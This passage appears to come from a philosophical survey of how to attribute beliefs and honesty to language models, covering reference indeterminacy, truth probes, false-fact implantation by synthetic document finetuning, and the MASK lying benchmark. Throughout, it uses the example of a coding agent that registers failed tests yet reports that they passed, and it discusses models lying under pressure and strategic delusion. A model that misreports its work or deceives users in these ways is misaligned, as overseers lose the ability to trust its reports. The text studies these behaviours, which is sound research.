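| 3 | Tuesday | Monday | Wednesday | Tuesday | Monday, Wednesday |
| 4 | Tuesday | Wednesday | Monday | Tuesday | Monday, Wednesday |
| 5 | Wednesday | Monday | Tuesday | Wednesday | Monday, Tuesday |
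| 6 | Wednesday | Tuesday | Monday | Wednesday | Monday, Tuesday |

All three sentences are true on every interpretation. On the third, for example, "Alpha" refers to Tuesday's run, which passed. But "failed" also changes meaning and applies only to Tuesday's run, so "Alpha failed" is still true.

The same method works for any number of objects. Let π be any one-to-one reshuffling of them. If a name referred to *x*, let it now refer to π(*x*), and if a predicate was true of *x*, let it now be true of π(*x*). Every sentence built from these names and predicates keeps its truth value, and *n* objects allow *n*! such interpretations. Adding more sentences does not rule out any of them. If the team also accepts "Alpha came before Beta", "came before" can be reinterpreted in the same way, so that sentence keeps its truth value too.

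The odd interpretations can still fit when we consider other circumstances, such as Monday's run having passed. Putnam reinterprets "A cat is on a mat" so that "cat" refers to cherries in some possible circumstances, to cats in others and to quarks in the rest. With a similar change to "mat", the sentence is true in exactly the same circumstances as before. An interpreter who chose contents for a model's states only by making as many of them true as possible would therefore have far too many interpretations to choose from.

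### Newman's objection to structure

The mathematician M. H. A. Newman had published much the same argument in 1928, as Lewis (1984) notes in *Putnam's Paradox*. Newman's version applies directly to structural correspondence. Suppose someone claims only that the distances between a model's vectors for four cities match some relation among four things in the world. Any four things satisfy this claim, however unrelated they are, because one can list their pairs in the required order and call the list a relation. The claim is therefore true in any world that contains at least four things.

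*Structural Similarities Between Language Models and Neural Response Measurements* (2023) replies that the objection works only against claims about *some* relation or other. If researchers restrict the relations properly, a match is far from trivial. For example, nothing guaranteed that the vectors for the four cities would fit their distances in kilometres. The paper adds that structural similarity can ground content if the system uses the relations, such as distances between vectors. This is close to Williams's condition that the system must exploit the correspondence.

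A milder form of Newman's problem remains for researchers who test many relations or models. *The Concept of Representation in ML* describes a 2026 result by Gröger and colleagues, who proved that the number of chance correlations between a model's activations and other properties grows with the size of the model. When they corrected for this, much of the reported similarity between large models disappeared, although some of the more local similarities remained.

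### Natural referents

Lewis thinks Putnam's argument refutes only one theory of reference, which he calls "global descriptivism". A detective can introduce the name "Jack the Ripper" for whoever committed certain murders, because "murder" and the detective's other words already refer to something. Global descriptivism extends this method to the whole vocabulary, so that all the words together refer to whatever makes the speaker's entire theory true. Almost any consistent theory would then be true of almost any world, and could be mistaken only about how many things exist. Lewis finds this incredible, so he concludes that something else must limit what words can refer to.

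Causal history is an obvious candidate. Putnam replies that a causal theory of reference is just more theory, and that "cause" can be reinterpreted along with every other word. Lewis answers that the right interpretation must conform to the causal constraint itself, not just make a sentence about the constraint true. If "Alpha" must refer to the run that actually led the team to start using the name, it refers to Monday's run, whatever the team's word "cause" refers to. Lewis's answer is convincing, and without it no theory in this field could settle what a state is about, since Putnam could reinterpret its key terms too.

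Lewis prefers a limit he takes from G. H. Merrill, which concerns the referents rather than the speaker. Some classes are natural, meaning that their members share a real similarity, while others are arbitrary collections. Lewis's example of a very poor referent is an object made up of the coffee in his cup, the ink in his sentence, a nearby sparrow and his left shoe. The best interpretation balances making the speaker's theory true against choosing natural referents.

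In the example of the three runs, this counts against interpretations 3 to 6, because they make "failed" true of a run that has nothing in common with other failures. It doesn't favor either of the first two interpretations, because Tuesday's run is just as natural an object as Wednesday's, so only the history of the names "Beta" and "Gamma" can settle which of the two is right.

A referent can be natural without being familiar. Lewis counts certain properties of quarks among the most natural, although people have only recently had words for them. A model's state could likewise be about a natural class that its interpreters have no word for, and a researcher who tried only familiar labels would miss it.

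In the test log case, Lewis's limit rules out gerrymandered contents that fit all 10,000 runs, such as "the tests failed on a weekday or the log contained an error at a weekend". But the real outcome, the text of the log and the careful reader's conclusion are all reasonably natural, so the limit gives little basis for choosing between them. Lewis accepts this kind of indeterminacy. He says that the parts of a rabbit, or the stages of its life, seem only slightly less eligible as referents than the rabbit, if at all, and that a sensible realist will not demand perfect determinacy. The auditor can often accept some indeterminacy too. If the tests failed, as the log showed and a careful reader would conclude, then a state that registered the outcome, the text or the conclusion matched the facts. She has to choose between these readings only when the log was misleading.

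## Deciding whether the model believes it

A coding agent can represent the tests as having failed without believing that they have. It may be supposing that they fail to plan a rollback. It may want them to fail because a developer has asked it to write a test that exposes a bug. Or it may be tracking what Dana, another engineer on the project, thinks about them. The content is the same in each case, but the agent's attitude to it differs.

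The attitudes differ mainly in what the state causes. If the agent believes that the tests failed, it should normally start a repair. A supposition that they failed should affect only conclusions that begin with "if". A goal that they fail should lead the agent to change things until they do, and a record of Dana's opinion should affect what the agent tells Dana. This is why Chalmers wants a thought log to list an attitude with every content, as in "Goal: I win this game of chess". He notes that probes suit belief-like states better than goals, because researchers cannot train a probe for goals without an independent way of knowing the system's goals.

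A model's belief is easy to confuse with its record of someone else's. *Agentic Large Language Models* concludes that language models represent people's beliefs as distinct from reality, and that these representations can affect the models' answers to questions about what people think. Suppose Dana has seen only yesterday's run, which passed, and the agent has read today's log, which shows a failure. The agent then needs one state for the failure and another for Dana's mistaken belief that the run still passes. A probe trained on conversations in which everyone is well informed might pick up either state, because the two agree in those conversations.

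### Why betting does not work

Decision theorists have a standard way to find out how strongly a person believes something. Suppose she has to announce a probability *x* that the tests failed, and receives 1 − (1 − *x*)² dollars if they did and 1 − *x*² dollars if they did not. If her credence, or degree of belief, is *p*, her expected payment is

*p*(1 − (1 − *x*)²) + (1 − *p*)(1 − *x*²) = 1 − *p*(1 − *p*) − (*x* − *p*)²

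This is highest when *x* = *p*, so she does best by announcing what she really thinks.

Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) point out in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* that a language model cannot receive the money and may not care about it. They propose looking inside the model for a mechanism that marks sentences as true or false, or assigns them a level of confidence, and that the model uses to work out what to write. They consider a state belief-like to the extent that it meets four standards: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use.

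### Accuracy and coherence

Accuracy means that the state should be right most of the time about things the model had ample chance to learn, such as which country a city is in. Otherwise true beliefs could not explain why the model performs so well. Researchers test this by training a probe on some settled facts and testing it on others. It might be fairer to require only reasonable beliefs, since a model trained on misleading text could have beliefs that are reasonable but false, but Herrmann and Levinstein think reasonableness is much harder to test.

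A probe can fail by detecting some other property that correlates with truth in the test data. In 2023, Azaria and Mitchell trained probes that separated true statements from false ones with high accuracy. Levinstein and Herrmann noticed that none of the statements, which included "Paris is the capital of France" and "Penguins can fly", contained "not". When they added negated sentences, accuracy on a set of common facts fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%, even for probes that had some training on other negated sentences. Separating "true" from "true and easy to check online" is harder than adding negations to a dataset, because researchers can label only statements whose truth is already settled.

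Coherence means that the state should treat a statement and its negation as opposites, classify a sentence the same way when it is rephrased, and also apply to combinations such as "Paris is in France and Proust was a French author". Researchers can test this without knowing what is true. Nobody knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even, but the probabilities assigned to "even" and "odd" should add up to 1. Burns and colleagues used this idea in 2022 to train a probe without labels. They looked for a direction that gave a statement and its negation probabilities adding up to about 1, while avoiding the easy solution of 0.5 for each.

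Levinstein and Herrmann found that this method was also unreliable on negated sentences. They argue that too many properties besides belief satisfy its coherence test. For example, "most Westerners believe this" is usually true of either a sentence or its negation but not both, so a probe for popular opinion could pass the test just as well as a probe for belief.

### Uniformity

Uniformity requires one method of reading a model's beliefs to work across subjects. If a researcher needs one method for beliefs about cities and another for beliefs about numbers, she cannot use either to find out what the model believes about a new subject. Researchers can test for uniformity by training a probe on one subject and trying it on another. In 2023, Marks and Tegmark found directions that separated true from false statements across several topics and sentence structures. But the direction for statements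 such as "Paris is in France" could differ from the direction for their negations, which Herrmann and Levinstein count as weak evidence against uniformity.

Part of the trouble with negation seems to come from the choice of layer. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, trained probes at every layer of four models. In Llama-3.1-8B (32 layers), probes trained on simple statements about cities were nearly perfect on such statements from layer 4. On negated statements, their AUC in layers 4 to 10 was close to 0, meaning they ranked almost every false sentence above the true ones. We would expect this if the direction tracked only whether the city and the country belong together, since "Paris is not in Australia" is true because they don't. In the middle layers, probes trained the same way handled both kinds of sentence.

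When the model had to do arithmetic or count how many of five cities were in Germany, truth became readable later and the truth direction was less stable from layer to layer. Asking the model to assess whether a statement was correct also changed the direction, and could make probes transfer better between factual tasks. This helps someone building a probe, but it complicates the search for beliefs, because a state that appears only when somebody asks for a verdict may be a judgement the model makes on request. The auditor wants to know what the agent took to be true while it was working.

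Two studies from 2025 appear to disagree about uniformity. One of them, *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025), found that probes trained on different tasks mostly pointed in different directions and transferred only when their directions were similar. It describes directions with a cosine similarity below 0.5 as nearly orthogonal. But two random directions in a space of 4,096 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.016, so 0.4 would be a substantial overlap. The probes also predict whether the model's own answer is correct. A model could believe its wrong answers, so a probe that detected every mistake would not necessarily be detecting beliefs.

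However, *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) found that probes trained on simple factual statements generally did better on MMLU, a collection of exam questions in many subjects, than probes trained on MMLU itself. This suggests some common direction for factual knowledge, at least in the one model used for the comparison. Together, the results support fair uniformity for simple facts and much less for anything the model has to calculate. Herrmann and Levinstein would allow a method that looked in different layers for different kinds of statement, as long as researchers could specify the layers in advance.

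### Use

The model must also use the state as a belief is used. Marks and Tegmark asked a model whether a statement was true or false, changed the state that seemed to mark it as true, and checked whether the model's answer changed. But as with the verdicts on programs that Campos and colleagues studied, the state might control only which answer the model gives.

An example from Herrmann and Levinstein suggests a better test. A user is going out in the rain and can take an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple. Researchers push the model's internal state for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards false. If the model now recommends the newspaper instead of the umbrella, the state was guiding its advice. Similarly, if a coding agent's state about failed tests guides its actions, pushing that state towards "passed" should make the agent stop repairing the code.

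The change we should expect from an intervention depends on what else the model is trying to do. An agent that wanted to hide a failure would also need an accurate belief about it, but might write the same reassuring report before and after the intervention. Herrmann and Levinstein therefore think it is harder to test whether a model uses a representation as a belief than to test whether it uses one for grammar, where we know that "people" should go with "are".

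### Training a false fact into a model

When a test relies on true statements, it is hard to tell whether a probe detects what the model believes or what is true. Researchers can distinguish the two by giving a model a false belief. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, tried this with 24 falsehoods, ranging from plausible news to the claim that gravity follows an inverse cube law. One was that people normally bake cakes at 450°F instead of 350°F.

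They compared three methods of introducing the falsehood. The first stated it in a persuasive system prompt, the instructions a model receives before a conversation. The second edited the model's weights directly, as in the experiment that made a model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. The third, synthetic document finetuning, trained the model on 40,000 generated articles, textbook passages and other texts that presupposed the falsehood, mixed with as many ordinary web pages.

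Slocum and colleagues then measured how deeply the model held the belief. They asked it to write code for a smart oven, describe safety rules in bakeries and estimate a bakery's maintenance budget, all of which depend on the baking temperature. They also challenged the belief by telling the model that it had just been trained on something false, or by having a second model argue against the belief for four turns.

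Direct editing did badly throughout. The prompted models used the falsehood widely but often gave it up when challenged. The models trained on documents used it widely and usually defended it, except when it was absurd. Letting a reasoning model think for longer made little difference. Results for absurd claims were mixed, even within a single model. The one trained on the inverse cube law used it to solve physics problems but could identify it as false when asked to find mistakes in a text.

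A standard truth probe classified as true most of the falsehoods that models were given in a prompt, much as it did those implanted by training. But the models abandoned many of the prompted falsehoods under pressure, as one would expect if they were only supposing them. So a probe can pass the usual accuracy tests and still fail to distinguish what a model believes from what it is assuming for the length of a conversation.

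Slocum and colleagues also trained a stricter probe to find any difference between implanted falsehoods and truths. It detected most of the falsehoods, but missed all those about events after the model's original training data ended and three of the five about slightly earlier events. Such a difference does not prove that the model disbelieves the falsehoods, because the probe relied partly on how normal a statement seemed, and the generated documents contained more words expressing surprise than ordinary web pages do.

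Training a model separately for each falsehood takes a lot of compute. In *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) tried to train one model to believe whatever appeared in a marked field of its prompt. They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on documents about many false facts, with the relevant fact placed in that field before each document, and then tested it on facts it had never seen. They counted an answer as showing belief only if the model acted on the fact without citing the prompt as its source. On simple questions, the rate of such answers rose from 0.09 before training to 0.65 after training on 100 facts and 0.86 after training on 10,000. However, as with ordinary prompting, the model abandoned the fact more easily when contradicted than models trained on a single falsehood did.

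Sutradhar and Roger also rewarded the model for following the fact without mentioning where it came from. This raised the rate on several tests, but they acknowledge that it may only have taught the model not to mention the source. They also point out that behaviour alone cannot show whether a model believes something or has learned to act as if it does.

The researchers also translated the model's middle-layer states into the words those states made more likely, and measured how strongly words such as "false" and "wrong" appeared. When the original model processed the same false answers, these words appeared strongly. In the fine-tuned model, they appeared about as weakly as they did for true facts. This makes it less likely that the model was privately rejecting the claim, but it is weaker evidence that the model believed it, since someone absorbed in a novel also doesn't keep thinking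 "this is false" and yet doesn't believe the story.

### Predicting sixteen answers from one number

Some of the strongest recent evidence for belief comes from behaviour. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) asked whether one hidden number, a model's degree of belief, could predict its answers to different questions about the same case. They used 500 cases in each of three areas: screening patients for kidney disease, identifying the werewolf in a party game of hidden roles, and predicting the results of social science experiments. They asked the model 16 questions about each case. Some asked for a probability, some for a decision, and some offered a bet or stated how bad each kind of mistake would be.

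If *z* is the model's degree of belief and τ the probability above which the instructions tell it to act, their model of the decision is

logit P(act) = α + β(logit *z* − logit τ)

where logit *p* = ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)), and α and β describe how the model turns beliefs into choices. Suppose the instructions say that missing a case of kidney disease is twice as bad as an unnecessary test. The model should then recommend a test whenever it thinks the probability of disease is above 1/3. With invented values of α = 0 and β = 4, it would recommend testing 94% of the time at *z* = 0.5 and 16% of the time at *z* = 0.25. A larger β would bring it closer to a sharp cut-off.

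Smolin and Wilder inferred a hidden number, *z*, from some of a model's answers and used it to predict the others. For the most capable models, the predictions put 80–95% of pairs of cases in the right order and accounted for 60–90% of the variation in the answers. They remained accurate for kinds of question and whole subject areas that were not used to fit the equation. Adding a second hidden number did not improve the predictions. Weaker models were much less predictable.

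Smolin and Wilder's method also avoids some doubts about measuring credence, because it treats each answer as a noisy sign of the belief. Millière and Buckner report an argument by Keeling and Street that all the usual measures are unreliable, because stated confidence varies between attempts, agreement between attempts depends on settings the user controls, and the probability of the next token is not the probability of a proposition. Smolin and Wilder found that stated probabilities were fairly good signs of belief, particularly in the most capable models.

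The result is more direct evidence that the model is coherent than that it is accurate, because a model could be consistently wrong about kidney disease. It also doesn't establish what the number measures, since a number that reflected only how alarming the patient's description sounded might predict the answers just as well.

### For and against calling it belief

The computer scientist Murray Shanahan has been one of the best-known critics of this way of talking. In a 2022 paper, he wrote that a bare-bones language model does not really know anything because "all it does, at a fundamental level, is sequence prediction". Herrmann and Levinstein quote this and reply, as Millière and Buckner do, that what training rewards does not settle how a system works. Evolution selected for reproduction, yet people came to track the truth about many things because doing so helped. The reply is sound,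 but it shows only that a model trained on prediction could have beliefs. Shanahan was also writing about a model on its own, so his claim does not directly apply to a coding agent that runs tests and acts on the results.

A better argument, from Shanahan and others, is that a slight change in a question can produce a very different answer. Goldstein and Levinstein call this potentially the most serious threat to the idea that models have beliefs and desires. They suggest two replies. Perhaps every conversation creates a new agent with its own beliefs, so no single agent is inconsistent. Or perhaps the model has stable beliefs and a stable goal, such as pleasing the user, and sometimes says things it does not believe. The second reply needs independent evidence of what the model believes, since otherwise one could explain away any inconsistency as a lie. Smolin and Wilder's results suggest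 that the most capable models give more stable answers than earlier ones did, at least when the character the model is playing stays the same.

Goldstein and Levinstein leave open whether a model's representations guide action in the way that beliefs do, although they are sometimes grouped with those who ascribe beliefs to models. Coding agents are the best case that they do, because they break a task into steps, run tests and change their plans when something fails. But Goldstein and Levinstein also note that users set the agents' goals, that an agent usually starts each session with no memory of the last, and that training may have produced a patchwork of habits with no unified aim.

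Only the last of these counts for much against a belief about failed tests. Employees work towards goals that other people set, and a belief that lasts an hour is still a belief. But if the agent's apparent conviction that the tests failed guides only its repairs, it is less clear that "belief" is the right word. The philosopher Grace Helton has argued that a real belief must also be able to change in response to strong evidence against it. Goldstein and Levinstein answer that a model's weights stay fixed after training but its active states change as it reads, so an agent that reads a new log can meet Helton's condition.

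Chalmers proposes to avoid the dispute by looking for "generalized" propositional attitudes, which play some of the roles of beliefs and goals but do not require consciousness or even a mind. A thermostat has attitudes in this sense, because it represents the temperature as 60 degrees and aims at 70. This approach is sensible for engineers, who can record what an agent represents and aims at without waiting for philosophers to agree. But the auditor who writes that the agent knew about the failure usually means to criticise it. Generalized attitudes can support her prediction of what the agent will do next, but they are not enough to justify the criticism, since a thermostat has them too and we don't criticise thermostats.

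He also mentions Eric Schwitzgebel's idea of "in-between believing", for people who act on a claim in some situations and not in others. The idea fits the model that used the inverse cube law in its calculations but rejected it in somebody else's text. A yes or no answer about whether that model believed the law would hide this inconsistency, which is the most interesting thing about the model.

### The model or the character

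Even when a belief is clearly present, there is still a question of whose belief it is. Smolin and Wilder list three candidates: the trained model, which is the same in every conversation; one instance of it, meaning the model together with everything in its current context; and the character the model is playing. To compare them, they let a model reason about a case for a while, then ran several continuations from the same point and measured how far the continuations' beliefs agreed. They found that beliefs changed meaningfully as the model reasoned, which is a reason to distinguish what an instance believes from what the model would say at the outset.

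A coding agent's belief about a particular test run is usually best attributed to the instance doing the work. The trained model has no information about that run, and neither does another copy working for someone else. A belief about the capital of France can be attributed to the trained model, because it is available in any conversation.

It is harder to tell what a model believes when it may be playing a character. According to *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025), a language model readily takes a description of a situation as an instruction to play a part in it. Suppose a system prompt describes the agent as an engineer who never ships broken code, and the agent then writes that all is well. A probe might find a state that marks the tests as passed. That state could reflect what the instance takes to be true, or only what the engineer in the description would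 think.

An auditor can test whether the state belongs to the instance or to the character by keeping the log the same and changing the character. If the state stays the same when the agent plays a pessimist, it probably belongs to the instance. If it changes, it belongs to the character, and the auditor should look for another state that stays the same across characters. She may not find one, in which case the agent would have no view about the tests apart from that of whichever character it is playing.

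### What externalism adds

Herrmann and Levinstein set aside questions about reference, and their four standards cannot settle them. Coherence, uniformity and use concern how a model's states relate to one another and to its output, so two models with the same weights will meet these three standards equally well. Accuracy involves the world, but the models trained on Earth and Twin Earth could both be accurate, each about the liquid on its own planet.

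Suppose two companies run copies of the same agent. Engineers at the first say that the tests "passed" if none failed, even if some were skipped. Engineers at the second don't count a run with skipped tests as passed. Neither agent has read about these conventions. Both read a log with 40 successes and two skipped tests, enter the same state and report that the tests passed. If Burge's conclusion about arthritis also applies to the agents, the one at the first company has a true belief and the one at the second has a false one.

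An hour's work for a company may not make an agent a member of its linguistic community. Perhaps both agents mean by "passed" whatever most programmers in their training data meant. They would then have the same belief, but its content would still depend on people outside the agents. Either way, a researcher would need to find out how the relevant people use the word before deciding whether the agents were right.

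### What to write instead

A report that says only "the model believed that the tests had failed" leaves the reader to guess which model, at what point, on what evidence and about which tests. The auditor can say all of this in a few sentences. With invented figures, her entry might read:

After reading the log at step 14, this instance of the agent entered a state that had matched the real outcome in 46 of 50 earlier runs where the log was misleading. When we pushed the state towards "passed", the agent stopped repairing the code in 31 of 40 repeats. The state did not change when we gave the agent a different character to play. We think the state is about the run on server B because the log came from there. We did not test whether the agent would keep this view if a user disputed it.

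The entry identifies the instance, distinguishes what the state matched from what the agent used it for, and includes the outside fact that connects the state to one run. It also notes that nobody has checked how firmly the agent held the view. A reader would want to know that before treating the view as more than a supposition. If the auditor has only the transcript, she can still write that the agent acted as if the tests had failed, and describe what it did.

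## Judging whether the model was honest

Suppose the auditor has good evidence that an agent took its tests to have failed but then wrote "the tests passed". To call that sentence false, she needs to know what it is about and what happened in the tests. To call it dishonest, she also needs to know what the agent's internal state is about, because she has to compare that state with the sentence.

### Truthful answers and honest answers

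Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, define both terms for an agent that answers a question about a variable Y, such as the outcome of a test run. The answer *y* is truthful if and only if Y = *y*. It is honest if and only if, for every possible value *ŷ*,

Pₐ(Y = *y* | *o*) ≥ Pₐ(Y = *ŷ* | *o*)

Here *o* is everything the agent observes when it answers, and Pₐ is the probability according to the agent's own model of the world. An honest answer is therefore the agent's best guess.

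Friedl and colleagues give the example of a football referee who relies on linesmen to tell him whether a player is offside. The linesmen are right 99% of the time, and when they are wrong, the referee's call is honest but not truthful. A second referee wrongly thinks that his linesmen have taken bribes, so he overrules a correct call. He is also honest but wrong, even though he had the information he needed. Friedl and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, an agent's honest and truthful answers coincide if it has enough information and is capable enough to use it.

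Now suppose that the coding agent's state gives a probability of 85% to "failed" and 15% to "passed". There are four possible combinations.

| The agent writes | The tests failed | The tests passed |
|---|---|---|
| "The tests failed" | Truthful and honest | Untruthful but honest |
| "The tests passed" | Untruthful and dishonest | Truthful but dishonest |

If the 85% is well calibrated, an agent that always reports its best guess will be wrong in about 15 of 100 such runs. An agent that always reports the opposite will be right in about 15, and someone who only compares reports with outcomes will count those 15 as honest.

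The definition can be too lenient when there are more than two possible answers. Suppose an agent gives 40% to "passed", 35% to "failed" and 25% to "never ran". Its best guess is "passed", so the definition counts that answer as honest, even though the agent thinks the tests probably didn't pass. If a user had asked whether the tests passed, yes or no, the honest answer would have been "no". Friedl and colleagues acknowledge that a question can also ask for a degree of confidence, an expected value or something the agent outright believes, and that the definition would then have to change. A user who reads "the tests passed" in a work report surely expects more than a 40% guess. The agent that gave 85% to "failed" would not count as honest under any of these readings.

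### If the state is about the log

Friedl and colleagues assume that the agent's model contains the same variables as the world, and that each question refers unambiguously to one of them. The auditor can't assume this. Her probe may have found a state about what the log reports, and then the 85% is the probability that the log reports a failure. The probability that the tests really failed is

P(failed) = P(failed | log reports failure) × 0.85 + P(failed | log reports pass) × 0.15

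If the agent treats logs as 99% reliable, the probability it assigns to the tests having failed is 0.99 × 0.85 + 0.01 × 0.15 ≈ 0.84, so "the tests passed" is still dishonest. But suppose the agent thinks the log is left over from an old version of the program. It then ignores the log and relies on its general expectation that 30% of runs fail, so it assigns a probability of 0.30 to failure whatever the log shows. "Passed" is now its best guess and an honest answer, although its state about the log has not changed.

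An agent might also have no state that connects logs with outcomes. It would then have no probability for the outcome, so the definition wouldn't settle whether its answer was honest. The agent would still be dishonest if it wrote that the log reported a pass. So before the auditor can use a state about the log as evidence that the agent was dishonest about the tests, she has to find out how the agent uses logs. For example, she could tell it that a log is old and see whether it stops repairing the code.

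A model's sentence and its internal state can also differ in content when the model isn't trying to mislead anyone. The agent discussed earlier read a log with 40 successes and two skipped tests and reported that the tests passed, although its company doesn't count such a run as "passed". If the agent's state gets its content from the company's usage, as the belief of Burge's patient did, the agent believes what it wrote and has made an honest mistake. If the state got its content in training, it doesn't match the sentence, and a mechanical comparison of the two would classify the report as a lie.

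Telling the agent about the convention can help distinguish this case from lying. If the agent then writes "40 passed, two skipped", it was probably using the word differently from its readers before. Requiring an intention to be believed would not separate the two, because the agent may well intend the engineers to believe its report.

### Norms for a speaker without beliefs

Someone who thinks that a model's words have no meaning cannot apply either definition. According to *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, a model that has no intentions asserts nothing when it outputs an ambiguous sentence. Mallory (2023), in *Fictionalism about Chatbots*, also holds that a chatbot's outputs are literally meaningless, but adds that they are "fictionally meaningful". On this view, users play a game of make-believe in which the chatbot is a character who says things, and they can learn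 about the real world from the game. Similarly, someone who hears that the town of Crotone is on the arch of the Italian boot learns where it is without believing that Italy is a boot.

On this view, an honesty norm can only require developers to build systems that give true beliefs to people who play along. Mallory cites an argument by the philosopher Bernard Williams that would rule out honesty in some machines for a different reason. Williams held that only someone who could decide to speak insincerely can make a sincere assertion, so a machine that was unable to lie could not be honest.

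If a model's words have meaning but the model has no beliefs, its statements can be true or false but not honest or dishonest. *Truthful AI* (Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues, 2021) proposes a standard that fits this case, which is that AI systems should say only what is true, whatever they believe. This is partly because people could check whether a system meets the standard without settling what it means for an AI system to have beliefs.

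They also saw a loophole in norms of honesty. If a system gains by saying something false, and inspectors check only whether its statements match its beliefs, it has an incentive to acquire the false belief. They call this "strategic delusion". Slocum and colleagues trained models to believe that cakes bake at 450°F. These models didn't delude themselves, but they show that training can produce a system that would pass such an inspection while giving bad advice.

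Because no system can be right about everything, Evans and colleagues would prohibit only "negligent falsehoods", which are statements that AI systems of the time should have recognised as unacceptably likely to be false. The referee who trusted linesmen with a 99% record was not negligent, but the one who imagined a bribe probably was, although he was honest. The agent that wrote "All clean" after discarding most of its code checker's output was also negligent, and we can tell this without examining its activations.

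A dishonest answer will occasionally satisfy a truthfulness norm because it happens to be true. This matters less over many reports, since the agent that always contradicts its best guess is wrong in about 85 of 100 runs. Evans and colleagues worry more that political interests could capture the bodies that decide what counts as true and use them for censorship.

Evans and colleagues' norm removes the need to interpret the agent's internal states, but a judge must still work out what the agent's words refer to. To decide whether "deployed and healthy" was true, for example, the judge must first know which version of the software the agent was reporting on.

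### Indifference to truth

In 2024, Hicks and colleagues argued that ChatGPT's output is "bullshit" in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's sense, meaning speech produced with indifference to whether it is true. They denied that ChatGPT lies or hallucinates when it gets things wrong. A liar has to keep track of the truth in order to hide it. As Fisher (2024) explains, Hicks and colleagues distinguish "hard" bullshit, in which the speaker intends to mislead people about her aims, from "soft" bullshit, which requires no such intention and which a machine without attitudes could therefore produce.

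Fisher replies that lacking an attitude to the truth isn't enough to count as bullshitting. The wind in the trees has no attitude to the truth either, but nobody accuses it of bullshitting when it makes the sound "shhh", because it isn't a speaker. Even soft bullshit seems to need a speaker, and a model without intentions may not be one. To avoid this problem, she proposes that a model bullshits when it answers a factual question with a sentence it has not assessed for truth.

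On this definition, models can bullshit but don't have to. In October 2023, Fisher asked ChatGPT about the former British prime minister John Major falling into a pond, and it generated a detailed story with photographers and a good-natured smile. In November, the same prompt produced a reply that there was no record of such an incident. Fisher suspects that a check on its answers was added in between, but she doesn't know what caused the change.

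Routledge (2025), in *ChatGPT is not bullshit*, objects that bullshitting in Frankfurt's sense requires an ulterior motive as well as indifference to the truth. An actor rehearsing a script is indifferent to whether her lines are true, but she is not bullshitting. Routledge adds that a model can track the truth indirectly, as a compass helps people find geographic north by responding to the earth's magnetic field. For example, the most probable word after "Shakespeare wrote Romeo and" also makes the sentence true.

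The compass is a good answer to the claim that predicting words is by its nature indifferent to truth. But a model may still be indifferent to truth on particular subjects, and training can make it more so. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) introduces an index of indifference to truth and finds that training on human feedback is associated with higher scores. In particular, models produced more "paltering", statements that are true but misleading.

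A coding agent may be indifferent to the truth in its reports but not in its repairs. If training rewarded only working code, the agent could have a state that tracks failed tests and guides its repairs but has no effect on what it tells the user. Its reports would then be bullshit by Fisher's definition.

Researchers can't easily tell an indifferent agent from a liar by intervening on the state, because both would write "the tests passed" whether the state was pushed towards "failed" or "passed". Their other behaviour should differ, because only the liar has a reason to delete the log or steer the user away from it after registering a failure.

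### Comparing what a model says under pressure

In *The MASK Benchmark*, Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) tried to measure lying separately from ignorance. They define a lie as a statement that differs from the speaker's belief and that the speaker intends someone to accept as true. This is stricter than Friedl and colleagues' definition of dishonesty.

An example in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* falls between the two. A user tells Gemma 3 that a correct answer to a biology question would help him build a weapon, and asks it to reply with a single letter. Gemma often gave the wrong letter and then explained that it was deliberately disrupting the user's goal. If Gemma knew the right letter, its answer was dishonest by the first definition, but it was hardly a lie, because Gemma immediately disclosed what it was doing.

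MASK has 1,500 examples, 1,000 of them public. Each concerns a fact people can check, such as whether the poverty rate in the United States was above 5% in 2020. Ren and colleagues prompt the model in a way that pressures it to say something false, for example in a press statement. They also ask it about the same matter three times without pressure, and add two indirect questions if the matter is yes-or-no. If the neutral answers agree, they count as the model's belief. Another language model then works out which value each answer implies, and a program compares the values.

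Lie rates for ten well-known models of the time ranged from 26.6% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 63.0% for Grok 2. None of the models in the main comparison was openly honest in more than 46% of the examples. Across 27 models, those trained with more computing power tended to be more accurate (a rank correlation of 0.87) but less honest (−0.60). This difference supports Ren and colleagues' complaint that many supposed tests of honesty measure knowledge.

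The honesty score is 1 minus the lie rate, so it isn't lowered by examples in which the model evades the question or has no consistent belief. A model that was honest in 40 of 100 examples, lied in 30 and avoided the question in the rest would score 70%.

These models are now old, and the scores can be raised. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) raised Llama-3.3-70B's score from 53.6% to as much as 81.2% by changing its activations as it wrote. A good score may also be a poor guide to a model's ability to deceive. *Lies We Can See* (2026) compared the MASK scores of 12 models with how often they won as the impostor in a game of deception. GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini scored high on honesty but won about as often as the average model.

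Ren and colleagues checked their method against human labels for 150 examples, which agreed with the automatic verdict 86.4% of the time. They also asked GPT-4o whether it had lied, using a follow-up question meant to release it from the pressure, and its answers matched their verdict in 83.6% of cases. The second check shows that the model can usually identify its false statements. It is weaker evidence that the model intended to deceive, because an actor could also identify false statements after a performance.

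### A lie, a part or a changed belief

Some of the MASK prompts ask the model to play a role. In one, the model is a secret agent guarding documents under the White House after a security breach, and the president asks whether everything is safe. Gemini 2.5 Pro told him that it was, and described its own rigid posture and steady voice as if in a novel. MASK's procedure classifies this as a lie, but *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* argues that Gemini may have been writing fiction. When the researchers asked several Google models whether they would expect such prompts in real use, most of the models judged most types of MASK prompt much less plausible than prompts from real users.

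Whether the model was honest depends partly on the content of its words. If the model is writing a story, "the documents" refers to documents in the story, and its sentence is false in the story but isn't a false statement to the person who typed the prompt. If the model takes the situation to be real, the same sentence is a false report to the president. The neutral questions can't show whether the model is writing a story or takes the situation to be real.

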